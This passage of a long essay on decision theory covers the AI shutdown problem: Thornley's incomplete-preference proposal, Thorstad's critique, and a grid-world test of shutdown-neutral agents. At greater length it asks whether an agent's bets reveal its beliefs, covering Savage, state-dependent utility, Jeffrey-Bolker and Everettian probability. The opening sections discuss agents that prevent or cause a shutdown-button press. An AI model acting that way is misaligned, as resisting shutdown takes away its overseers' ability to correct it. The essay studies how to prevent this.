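Compensating terms make two quantities equal, and any later change can make them unequal again. *The shutdown problem* sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's attempt to avoid relying on this equality by using incomplete preferences. An agent that is indifferent between running and shutting down, at 10 units each, will prefer running as soon as something raises the value of running to 10.1. An agent with a *preferential gap* between the two will still not prefer running after that small increase. Similarly, someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music usually still cannot rank them after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they were indifferent, the extra £100 would make them choose law.

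*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorem that motivates Thornley's proposal. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results and not about the tampering itself. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it has no preference between shutting down early and continuing to run.

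Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). According to Thorstad, their agents move around a grid collecting coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The reward for a game shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The researchers measured *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely, and *usefulness*, which compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have expected to collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

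So training can produce agents that pursue a goal competently without favouring longer games, at least in small grids. This does not show that they would refuse to give anything up to shift the probabilities in more complex settings. Thorstad's example grid has no element of chance, so it could not show whether an agent would link the length of a game to good and bad outcomes, as the agent with the arm does.

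Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices reward. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100 coins. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get full marks for Usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that they are better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise seems to act on a false belief about its own influence, namely that it cannot affect the length of the game, rather than a false belief about whether anybody will press the button.

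*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. It models a machine that can block or cause its own shutdown. Each of the machine's acts has two parts: a yes or no to shutdown, and everything else the act does. The paper requires the machine's preferences about each part to be independent of its preferences about the other.

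Thorstad doubts that designers always need such special preferences. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, and an agent that wants to avoid disaster should take it into account. True beliefs would then lead it to stop. But this works only if the agent already cares about roughly the right things and trusts the people making the request. Armstrong devised indifference for an AI whose utility is too complicated for anybody to understand, and whose designers could not count on either condition.

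## What choices reveal about an agent's probabilities

The neighbour who saw an umbrella under a blue sky assumed that the walker had ordinary tastes and inferred how likely the walker thought rain was. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this kind of inference into a general method for measuring belief. If the method worked without any assumption about tastes, an observer could tell from bets alone whether Armstrong's oracle is certain that its message will vanish or only cares about what happens if it does.

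De Finetti held in 1937 that a person's probability for an event is revealed by "the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet on ..." (Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). Someone who will pay up to 20 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains has a credence of 0.2 in rain. Economists prefer observing bets to asking people what they believe, because a bet shows which beliefs a person is ready to act on. But a cautious buyer with the same credence would pay less, so the price measures credence only if the buyer is neutral about risk.

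### Savage's theorem

Savage avoided this difficulty by comparing bets that offer the same prize. Someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely, however much they dislike risk. Their credence in rain can be measured using a lottery with the same prize and 100 tickets that they consider equally likely to win. If they prefer a bet on rain to any 19 tickets, but prefer any 21 tickets to a bet on rain, their credence in rain is between 0.19 and 0.21. A lottery with more tickets narrows the range.

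In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage extended this to decisions of every kind. An *act* in Savage's framework is a rule that assigns a consequence to each *state*, which is a world described as finely as the decision requires. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, use Savage's own illustration, in which a cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and isn't sure about the sixth:

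| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The agent ranks all possible acts, including many that no one will ever face, and the ranking has to obey certain axioms. It must be complete and free of cycles. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, changing those shared consequences must not change which act the agent prefers. The size or kind of prize must not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. If the agent prefers one prize to another, it must also have that preference given any event that is not *null*. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts whose consequences differ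 only in that event.

Savage proved that an agent whose ranking obeys these axioms, and some more technical ones, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its choices fit exactly one probability function. They also fit exactly one utility function for prizes, except that the zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

But the probability is unique only if a prize has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, an observer can exchange probability for utility in the way Armstrong's doubling does:

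p × u = q × (p/q) × u

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 that a coin will land heads, but values every prize twice as much if it does. It makes the same choices as an agent that has a credence of 2/3 in heads and values prizes equally either way. Savage's axioms concern only choices, so the first agent satisfies all of them. An observer who applies Savage's theorem will conclude that this agent's unique probability for heads is 2/3, even though its credence is 1/2.

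Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could assign the same uniform probability over states to every agent that obeys Savage's axioms and still reproduce each agent's choices, by picking a suitable state-dependent utility for each. If an agent cares what happens in a world, its probability for that world must be above zero, but its choices settle little else about its probabilities. They settle more about its utility, because they show how it ranks prizes and how averse to risk it is in every world that matters to it, whichever probabilities the observer picks.

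Ramsey's version of the method starts from an *ethically neutral* event, one that the agent does not care about in itself. Suppose the agent will get prize x if the event happens and prize y if it doesn't, and would be just as happy with the prizes swapped. Ramsey would infer that the agent gives the event a probability of 1/2. But an agent with a credence of 1/3 in the event would also be indifferent to the swap if prizes were worth twice as much to it when the event happened. To rule this out, the observer must already know that the event does not change how much the agent values the prizes.

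### The husband's bets

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 with the rest of their exchange. In Aumann's example, a man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she dies, money will mean something different to him, so his bets on the operation may be a poor guide to how likely he thinks she is to survive.

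In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes the husband a surgeon who knows the procedure, so that his wife has reason to want his honest opinion. Baccelli then considers four ways the husband might react to her death. In all four, a prize of $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| Husband | Worth of $x if she dies | His credence that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent credence |
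| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than the impossible |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | A credence of 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | A credence of 1/3 |

The cautious husband's bets change with the stakes. Suppose he gives a credence of 0.1 to an event E, for instance that the operation succeeds and he then draws the one red ball from a bag of five. A bet that pays $100 on E is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and one that pays $100 on his wife's death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. He therefore prefers to bet on E, as if it were more likely than her death. If the prize is only $9, the same bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, and he prefers to bet on her death.

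If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up all worldly concerns and regard money as a burden. A bet that pays $1 if she dies is therefore worth −1/3 to him. He would prefer a bet on something impossible, which is worth 0.

These two husbands break Savage's axioms, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong. The other two obey every axiom, and they are the ones who match Armstrong's designs. The downhearted husband is like an agent whose designers have halved its utility outside X. The devastated husband has a restricted utility, since nothing that happens after his wife's death matters to him.

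In Savage's theorem a null event always gets probability zero. Baccelli distinguishes two reasons why an event might be null. It is *cognitively* null if the agent gives it no credence, and *conatively* null if the agent doesn't care what it gets when the event happens. Savage treated every null event as cognitively null, but both kinds produce the same choices. For Armstrong's oracle, the null event is that the message gets through. Its choices are compatible with any credence in the erasure above zero, whether one in a billion or certainty.

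This can mislead anyone who wants to use another person's knowledge. In another of Baccelli's examples, an expert on a foreign election believes a certain candidate will win, and thinks this would be such a disaster that no payment would console her, so her bets will suggest that the candidate has no chance.

Savage replied to Aumann by describing the prizes more finely. The husband wins either "$50 and his wife has survived" or "$50 and his wife has died". These are different consequences, so they may have different utilities without any prize changing its value between states. Savage had already treated a simpler case this way in *The Foundations of Statistics*. A woman going on a picnic must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before she knows whether the picnic will be near water. Owning a racquet is worth more in some states than in others, so the consequences should be experiences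 such as a refreshing swim with friends.

This reply faces a problem because Savage's proof needs *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Some act must give the husband "$50 and his wife has survived" even in the state where the operation kills her. Gaifman and Liu note that the omelette example already requires an impossible act of this kind, since some act must turn five good eggs and a rotten one into a good six-egg omelette. Nobody can offer such acts, so nobody can observe how an agent chooses among them. Baccelli adds that the reply removes state-dependent utility by definition, although health insurance economists find it sensible to say that money is worth more or less to people when they are ill.

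Gaifman and Liu prove that problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences need only two constant acts, which are acts that have the same consequence in every state. This removes the need for most of the implausible constant acts. But Gaifman and Liu still derive probabilities from bets between two prizes, and those probabilities are the agent's credences only if the difference in value between the prizes is the same in every state.

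### Two currencies

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue in *State-Dependent Utilities* that there are often several prizes an observer could reasonably treat as worth the same in every state, and that each choice can lead to a different "unique" probability. This can happen even with sums of money, as in their example of two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state.

Baccelli's version has two events, A and B, and two currencies, here called francs and crowns. A crown is worth one franc if A happens and two francs if B happens. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays one franc on A and a bet that pays one franc on B. An observer who thinks in francs concludes that the agent gives each event a probability of 1/2.

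Assume that the agent's utility, measured in francs, is proportional to the money it wins:

| Bet | Value in francs if the agent's credences are 1/2 and 1/2 |
|---|---|
| One franc on A | 0.5 |
| One franc on B | 0.5 |
| One crown on A | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| One crown on B | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

An observer who measures payoffs in crowns sees that the agent values a crown on B twice as much as a crown on A, and concludes that its probabilities are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A bet that pays 6 francs on A and 2 francs on B is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 francs to the first observer. To the second, the same bet pays 6 crowns on A and 1 crown on B, so it is worth 6/3 + 2/3 = 8/3 crowns. The second observer's figure is always two thirds of the first's, so the two rank all bets alike and can both account for every bet.

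Each observer can object that the other is using a prize whose value to the agent differs between the two events. The agent's choices do not show which observer is right, because an agent with credences of 1/2 and 1/2 that values francs equally in both events would make the same choices as one with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 that values crowns equally in both.

The statistician Robert Nau concludes that observers should stop trying to separate probability from utility. The product of the two in each world is enough to predict what an agent will do, as the commenter on Armstrong's idea found with the list of products p_i × d_i. But observers can want someone's credences for reasons other than prediction. The surgeon's wife wants to use his credences in her own decision. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants people to wear seat belts. It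 needs to know whether people leave them off because the belts are uncomfortable, which calls for a better belt, or because they think that only reckless drivers crash, which calls for information.

### Asking about hypothetical situations

One way to separate the factors is to collect preferences about hypothetical choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking the agent to rank lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as "the operation has succeeded and you have $50". The lottery specifies the probability of each state, and the agent is to set aside its own opinion of how likely each state is.

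Suppose the downhearted husband considers a hypothetical lottery in which his wife has an even chance of surviving. He says that an extra $10 if she survives would be as good as an extra $20 if she dies, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. In his real bets, he weighs a dollar on her survival twice as heavily as a dollar on her death. Dividing these weights, 2 and 1, by the relative values of a dollar, 1 and 1/2, gives 2 in both cases. He therefore considers her survival and her death equally likely.

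The observer can identify the husband's credences from his real bets and hypothetical rankings, even if he is cautious or ascetic. This assumes that the husband maximises expected utility in both exercises, can really put aside his own view of the operation, and has the same preferences about money given her death, or given her survival, in both. The devastated husband's hypothetical rankings show that he doesn't care about money after her death, so the observer learns that the event is conatively null and stops inferring that he thinks it impossible. But his credence in it could still be anything below 1. Similarly, the method could reveal that Armstrong's oracle doesn't care about the worlds where people read its message, but not how likely it thinks they are.

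Baccelli's main reservation is that these rankings are not choices, even imaginary ones. To rank "she has survived and you have $100" above "she has died and you have nothing", the husband must compare a situation in which he is sure she is alive with one in which he is sure she is dead. Nobody chooses between acts while holding two conflicting beliefs. An observer could use only lotteries that all give the operation the same chance of success, and the husband's rankings would then match choices he might make if he believed that was the chance, but those rankings are not enough to identify his credences.

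Other methods compare the choices an agent makes before and after receiving information. Mononen mentions work by Jay Lu that does this with random choices. The agent's responses to information cannot by themselves separate a credence from a scale factor, because an agent with a doubled utility and an agent with a matching false belief respond to every observation alike. But how often each piece of information arrives can help. In the earlier coin example, a sensor reported toss 101 correctly 80% of the time. The agent with a credence of 1/2 in heads expects the sensor to report heads half the time. The agent with a credence of 2/3 expects it in 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 60% of cases. If an observer could repeat the situation many times and found that half the reports were heads, this would point to a credence of 1/2, provided the agent's expectations were accurate. An observer cannot assume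 they are accurate when the question is whether somebody has planted a false belief.

### Bets on events the agent can influence

Drèze found that bets reveal more if the agent can affect the event it is betting on, because this extra freedom gives an observer more evidence. Economists call this situation *moral hazard*, as when an insured householder becomes careless with fire. Normally, though, it makes beliefs harder to infer. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his accepting the bet shows nothing about his aim.

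*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or argue against it, and so set the chance of promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose a bet pays her $a if the employee is promoted and $b if not, and she values money equally whether or not the employee is promoted. If a is larger, she argues for the promotion and the bet is worth 3/4 × a + 1/4 × b. If b is larger, she argues against it and the bet is worth 1/4 × a + 3/4 × b.

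Now let an observer try the usual exchange, multiplying her utility by k if the promotion happens and by m if it doesn't, and dividing the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 whichever way she argues:

3/(4k) + 1/(4m) = 1

1/(4k) + 3/(4m) = 1

The only solution is k = m = 1. If she had no influence, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and infinitely many solutions. The lever in the previous section made it possible to distinguish a restricted utility from a false belief for a similar reason. A change of scale that can't be detected at a single probability can be detected when the agent is able to change that probability.

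In Drèze's model, the observer sees the agent's bets but not what the agent does to influence the outcome. Drèze allows prizes that are themselves lotteries with known probabilities. He also assumes that exerting influence doesn't in itself lower the agent's utility, and that the agent always uses its influence to its best advantage. The observer can then work out the set of probabilities that the agent thinks it can bring about. Karni's later models don't need lotteries with known probabilities, and they allow actions to lower the agent's utility, but they require the observer to see the actions.

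Drèze thought that this works whenever the agent can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that this is not enough. Suppose there are three states and the agent can choose any p from 0 to 1/2, which gives the states probabilities of p, 1 − 2p and p. It can influence all three, but the first and third always remain equally likely. Now compare a second agent:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
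|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probability | p | 1 − 2p | p |
| First agent's utility for prize x | u(x) | u(x) | u(x) |
| Second agent's probability | p/2 | 1 − 2p | 3p/2 |
| Second agent's utility for prize x | 2u(x) | u(x) | 2/3 × u(x) |

The second agent's probabilities also add up to 1 for every p, and in each column its probability times its utility equals the first agent's. The two agents would therefore make the same choice in every bet, although one thinks the first and third states are equally likely and the other thinks the third is three times as likely as the first. Ruling out such cases requires that the agent be able to bring about as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others.

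Baccelli also questions whether this method, when it succeeds, identifies what the observer wanted. It shows what the manager believes about the promotion if she argues for it and if she argues against it. An observer who wants her view of the employee's chances, setting aside her interference, needs a single probability, and her bets don't determine how to derive one from the set. In Baccelli's view, the method replaces one identification problem with another.

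Drèze conceded that the approach does not work for events the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. It also does not work for the erasure of an oracle's message, because Armstrong's design works only if the oracle cannot influence the erasure.

### Preferences that are not linear in probability

All the agents so far have maximised expected utility, which is linear in probability. When unsure of the odds, some people choose as if they had a set of probabilities in mind. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin* model, the agent calculates an act's expected utility under each probability in its set and values the act by the lowest result.

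Mononen uses health insurance to show how such caution reveals utility. If an agent that maximises expected utility buys insurance, it could be because it thinks injury is likely or because injury would be very bad for it. Suppose instead that the agent has no idea how likely injury is, so its set contains every probability from 0 to 1. It values a policy by the lower of its utilities when injured and when healthy, so it buys cover until the two are equal. Say it starts with $100 and buys $60 of cover for $20. It would then have $140 if injured and $80 if healthy, so an observer can infer that having $140 when injured is as good for the agent as having $80 when healthy. Once the observer can compare utilities across states, the agent's other choices identify its probabilities.

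Mononen proves a general version for a large family of models that includes maxmin. The data are preferences over acts whose prizes are lotteries with known odds, and the prizes may be different in each state. The observer assumes that the agent's preferences belong to the family. The choices then identify the agent's set of probabilities and its state-dependent utilities, up to a common unit and zero, if and only if its uncertainty is *full-dimensional*. With two states, the set must be a range rather than a single number. With three, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and the set must cover some area of it. A set that forms only a line, like the one in Baccelli's three-state example, is not full-dimensional. In a wider family, where each probability in the set can carry its own penalty, the observer can compare utility differences across states but not utility levels.

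An agent that maximises expected utility has only one point in its set, which Mononen calls a "knife-edge case". The problem of identification arises in this case, which includes the agents of standard decision theory and all of Armstrong's agents, so an observer cannot use the result to learn what the oracle believes.

Baccelli had already argued in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that choices can again reveal an agent's probabilities if the agent departs from expected utility. This revised Baccelli's earlier view that an observer needs more than choices whenever the agent has no influence over the event. The argument relies on how closely the manager resembles a cautious, or maxmin, agent. She values each bet by the best probability available to her, while a maxmin agent uses the worst. Her bets would look the same if she had no influence and were optimistic. Mononen maintains,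 however, that Baccelli's identification result and Drèze's theorems are both incorrect as stated. In Mononen's view, Baccelli's result fails because different assignments of probabilities to acts can fit the same choices, and Drèze's theorems fail because they don't restrict the analysis to the smallest set of probabilities that fits.

It is also debatable whether these sets are beliefs. A large set might mean that the agent is very unsure about the odds, or that it strongly dislikes being unsure. Baccelli observes that choices reveal beliefs most fully in exactly the models that mix beliefs with attitudes like this dislike.

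### State-independence as a convention

For agents that do maximise expected utility, Karni describes state-independence as a convention that the axioms do not imply. Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* shows that an agent whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms might change its probabilities and utilities from one act to the next, so an observer also needs a convention that rules this out. Take three states with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an agent that values $x at x. An act that pays $49, $25 and $1 in those states is worth 49/5 + 75/5 + 1/5 = 25. Another agent values $x at √x when it considers this act, and gives the states probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. The expected value of √x is then (84 + 85 + 6)/35 = 5, so this agent also thinks the act is as good as a sure $25. An observer can construct a matching pair of probabilities and utilities for every other act. One possible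 interpretation is that the agent works to improve its odds on each act, and the disutility of the effort exactly offsets the gain.

There are good reasons to keep the simple convention. It changes no prediction and gives each agent a single probability that observers can compare and combine. Many results in economics apply to people who start with the same credences. Without some convention, the assumption of shared credences would be empty, because an observer could describe any group of agents that obey Savage's axioms as sharing a prior. The effective probability in this discussion is a similar convention, since it takes the agent's original utility as the fixed standard.

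Baccelli is not persuaded by the appeal to simplicity. Scientists often accept a simple but slightly false assumption because their theory depends on it, whereas no choice could show this assumption to be false, and economists readily drop it when they study insurance and don't need to measure belief. The convention also misleads the people who most need to know what an agent believes. Under the convention, the devastated surgeon counts as certain that the operation will succeed, so his wife would be unwise to rely on his bets as medical advice.

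The designers of an AI system are better placed than the surgeon's wife if they wrote its reward and know which parts of it count equally in every world. In the earlier example of a flat penalty for computing, they could infer the oracle's credence of one in a billion from the penalty at which it stops working. But an oracle that was certain of the erasure and weighed the penalty a billion times more heavily than its designers intended would make the same choices, so an observer who saw only those choices could not tell which oracle had made them.

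## The view that probability measures how much worlds matter

Some writers conclude from this ambiguity that there is no deep difference between an oracle that is certain of the erasure and one that cares only about worlds where it happens. In their view, an agent's probability for a world is part of its preferences and expresses how much that world counts in its decisions. If so, Armstrong and V_V were arguing about two ways of writing down the same preferences.

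### Beliefs and values as parts of one preference

In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote for LessWrong, asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values cannot. Wei Dai illustrated why the division matters with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI replaces people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treats their values with much more respect. If the same preferences can be divided in several ways, what the AI corrects as a belief under one division may count as a value under another.

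Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had pointed out that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability and a utility. If the utilities are shifted and rescaled so that they are all positive and average 1, multiplying each world's probability by its utility gives a second set of positive numbers that add up to 1. The expected utility of an event is its total in the second set divided by its total in the first. The two sets can also be mixed, and then neither obviously represents the agent's beliefs. Nesov did not find the choice between these representations very interesting, because it doesn't affect behaviour. Wei Dai replied that the choice would matter for Yudkowsky's AI.

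Wei Dai offered two tentative reasons why people divide their preferences into a probability and a utility as they do. An agent with this division has to update only the probability when it gets new evidence, whereas an agent with two probability functions has to update both. And if people share a prior and differ only in their utilities, one can tell another how likely rain is without listing the evidence. These are reasons of convenience, and other minds might divide their preferences differently.

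A second post from 2009, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four things the weights on possible worlds could mean. If only one world is real, they could be beliefs about which one it is. If all worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it. Wei Dai's main objection to all four readings was that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior is meant to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. For example, a prior might give more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Wei Dai leaned towards reading the weights as how much the agent cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

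A commenter asked why, in that case, people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Wei Dai answered that people do not care only about those worlds. Someone who would not put all their money into lottery tickets, even after seeing proof that all possible worlds are real, already cares about the worlds in which the tickets lose. On this reading, rationality does not determine an agent's initial weights, but it still governs how the agent acts on them.

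### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

Savage's theory separates acts, states and consequences. Richard Jeffrey, after whom Jeffrey's rule is named, treats them all as propositions in *The Logic of Decision*. "I take an umbrella" is a proposition, and so is "it rains". Each has a probability, P, and a *desirability*, V, which is the utility the agent expects if the proposition is true. If A can come true in two incompatible ways, A1 and A2, then:

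V(A) = [P(A1) × V(A1) + P(A2) × V(A2)] / P(A)

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp and may then drown. If a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and the chance of cramp is 0.1, the swim's desirability is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. So even the desirability of a "consequence" depends on beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

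The agent ranks propositions by how much it would like to learn that they are true. One of Bolker's axioms requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two are incompatible. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and C is better or worse than both. If "A or C" and "B or C" are also equally desirable, then A and B are equally probable. Another axiom requires this test to give the same answer for every such C.

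### Changing probabilities without changing the ranking

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out when a probability and a desirability exist that fit such a ranking, and how far the ranking determines them. If P and V fit, so do:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

Broome states three conditions on the four constants. First, ad − bc must be positive. Second, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition true in every world, so that the new probabilities still add to 1. Third, cV(A) + d must be positive for every A that is true in some world, so that no such proposition gets a zero or negative probability.

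To see that the ranking survives, subtract one new desirability from another:

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × [V(A) − V(B)] / [(cV(A) + d) × (cV(B) + d)]

The factors multiplying V(A) − V(B) are all positive, so A ranks above B on the new numbers exactly when it did on the old ones. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) gives a version with fewer constants. It multiplies the probability by 1 + cV and the desirability by (1 + c)/(1 + cV), which is the same transformation with a = 1 + c, b = 0 and d = 1.

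Suppose a walker thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and has not yet decided whether to take an umbrella, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Their desirabilities are 6, 4, −2 and −8, which average zero. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1 gives:

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | 0.25 | 6 | 0.40 | 3.75 |
| Dry | 0.50 | 5 | 0.75 | 3.33 |
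| Dry, umbrella | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 2.86 |
| Umbrella | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| No umbrella | 0.50 | −1 | 0.45 | −1.11 |
| Rain, umbrella | 0.25 | −2 | 0.20 | −2.50 |
| Rain | 0.50 | −5 | 0.25 | −10 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.25 | −8 | 0.05 | −40 |

The probability of rain has halved and getting wet has become far worse, but the preference ranking is the same. In this example, c can be anything between −1/6 and 1/8, so the probability of rain can range from about 0.19 to 0.92.

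The umbrella has also become evidence about the weather. At first the chance of rain was 1/2 whether or not the walker took it. On the new numbers, the chance of rain is 36% (0.20/0.55) if the walker takes the umbrella and 11% (0.05/0.45) if not. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, found the same effect in an example in *Probability is real and value is complex*. Demski, who credits the post's main idea to Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow that extends P to the right and P × V upwards. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and the arrows of incompatible propositions add together. Changing the axes, which Demski calls "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation", changes the probabilities but not the order of the slopes. When a reader objected that choosing a path should not be correlated with hidden facts about the world, Demski agreed that the correlation was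 weird but said it follows from the axioms.

The transformed numbers are certain to produce the same choices as the original ones only in an agent that chooses by desirability. Broome considers a person playing a prisoners' dilemma against a twin who thinks alike. Learning "I will cooperate" is good news, because the twin will probably cooperate too, but cooperating does not cause the twin to do so. *Causal* decision theorists therefore choose acts by their effects and ignore what they indicate. Suppose the designers of a walker use the transformation with c = −0.15, which raises the probability of rain to 0.875. A causal agent holds that probability fixed whether or not it takes the umbrella. It then values taking the umbrella at −0.10 and leaving it at 4.32, so it leaves the umbrella at home, though it would have taken it on the original numbers.

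If an observer insists that the umbrella is not evidence about the weather, then c must be zero in this example, and the probability of rain must be 1/2. But that is a requirement on the walker's beliefs, and it does not follow from the ranking alone.

### A narrower freedom than Armstrong's

The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation is much more restrictive than the exchange of probability for utility in Savage's framework or Armstrong's method, which allows a separate multiplier for every world. Its multiplier, cV + d, depends only on desirability, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions never changes. A proposition exactly as desirable as T keeps its own probability. If an oracle is indifferent to learning that its message was erased, no such transformation can change the probability it assigns to the erasure. The transformation also cannot make an improbable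 proposition certain, because the multiplier must stay above zero for every proposition, including its negation.

The restriction arises because Jeffrey's agent ranks all kinds of news. Armstrong's two agents, who disagreed about pulling the lever, can disagree about news in the same way. An agent with a restricted utility welcomes evidence for X if it expects more than the constant in the worlds of X, while an agent already certain of X has nothing to gain from hearing it. So Bolker's theorem shows only that more than one assignment of probabilities can fit the same ranking of propositions, not that indifference and false belief give an agent the same preferences.

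Even that freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. The multiplier is then negative somewhere unless c is zero, so the probabilities are unique. Joyce thinks a rational agent's preferences should be bounded, which leaves the freedom in place. Savage's theory removes the freedom by requiring the agent to rank many more options, including impossible ones, such as Broome's example of a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Demski regards axioms that exclude the transformation in this way as "cheating".

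A commenter on Demski's post mentioned a closer match to Armstrong's method, the *risk-neutral* probabilities that traders often use to price assets. Traders who use them count money as equally valuable in good times and bad, and make up for this by exaggerating the chance of bad times. If a crash has a probability of 0.1 and a pound is worth twice as much in a crash, the risk-neutral probability of a crash is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18, and traders can use that number without believing it. The commenter sometimes did something similar when making career decisions, by assuming that their own work would determine whether the world was saved.

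### Caring about branches of the quantum state

In these examples the agent is still uncertain about something. But on the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each on its own branch of the universe, and the person making the measurement has a successor on each branch. Someone who knows that all the results will happen does not seem to be uncertain about anything, yet standard quantum mechanics gives the results probabilities by a formula called the *Born rule*.

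Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that such a person can use the Born rule's numbers as a *caring measure*, which sets how much to care about each successor. Suppose the numbers are 0.8 and 0.2, and a bet gives £10 to the successor on the first branch and costs the other £30. If value is proportional to money, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = £2, so the person should take it. Someone who expected only one of the two results to happen, and had a credence of 0.8 in the first, would do the same calculation. Greaves holds that people's reasons to care about their future when they have only one are equally reasons to care about all their futures if they have several.

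The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that a rational person must use the Born rule. Wallace considers two games with a particle whose "up" and "down" branches have equal weight. One game pays if the result is up, and the other pays if it is down. A player who cares only about the money will not mind if somebody erases the result afterwards. Once the result is erased, both games leave the universe in the same physical state, in which half the weight is on a successor who was paid and half on one who was not. So the player should value the two games equally.

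Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, replies with a character called Heretic, who assigns a weight of 1/3 to up and 2/3 to down. Heretic prefers the game that pays on down because, by these weights, it gives her twice the chance of winning. Erasing the result does not change her mind, because it hides which branch she won on without making the branches equally important. According to Price, the proof persuades only people who already accept the Born rule. Heretic's weights need not be haphazard, since she could get them by applying the Born rule to a systematically altered quantum state.

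We can't decide how much each branch matters by counting branches, because branches in Everett's theory have no definite number. Greaves does not rely on the proof either. Without uncertainty about the result, she finds it hard to justify the proof's assumption that a person should not care how a measurement is carried out. She proposes accepting the Born rule as a basic principle of rational action. Price asks what would make that principle correct. If each measurement had only one result, a person could defend some odds by pointing to how often each result occurs. But if every sequence of results occurs on some branch, a person has to weight the branches before saying which frequencies matter.

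The philosopher David Albert raised a related objection using a deliberately silly alternative, in which people care more about fatter successors because there is more of them to care about. Albert also argued that advice about betting does not explain why experiments produce the frequencies they do.

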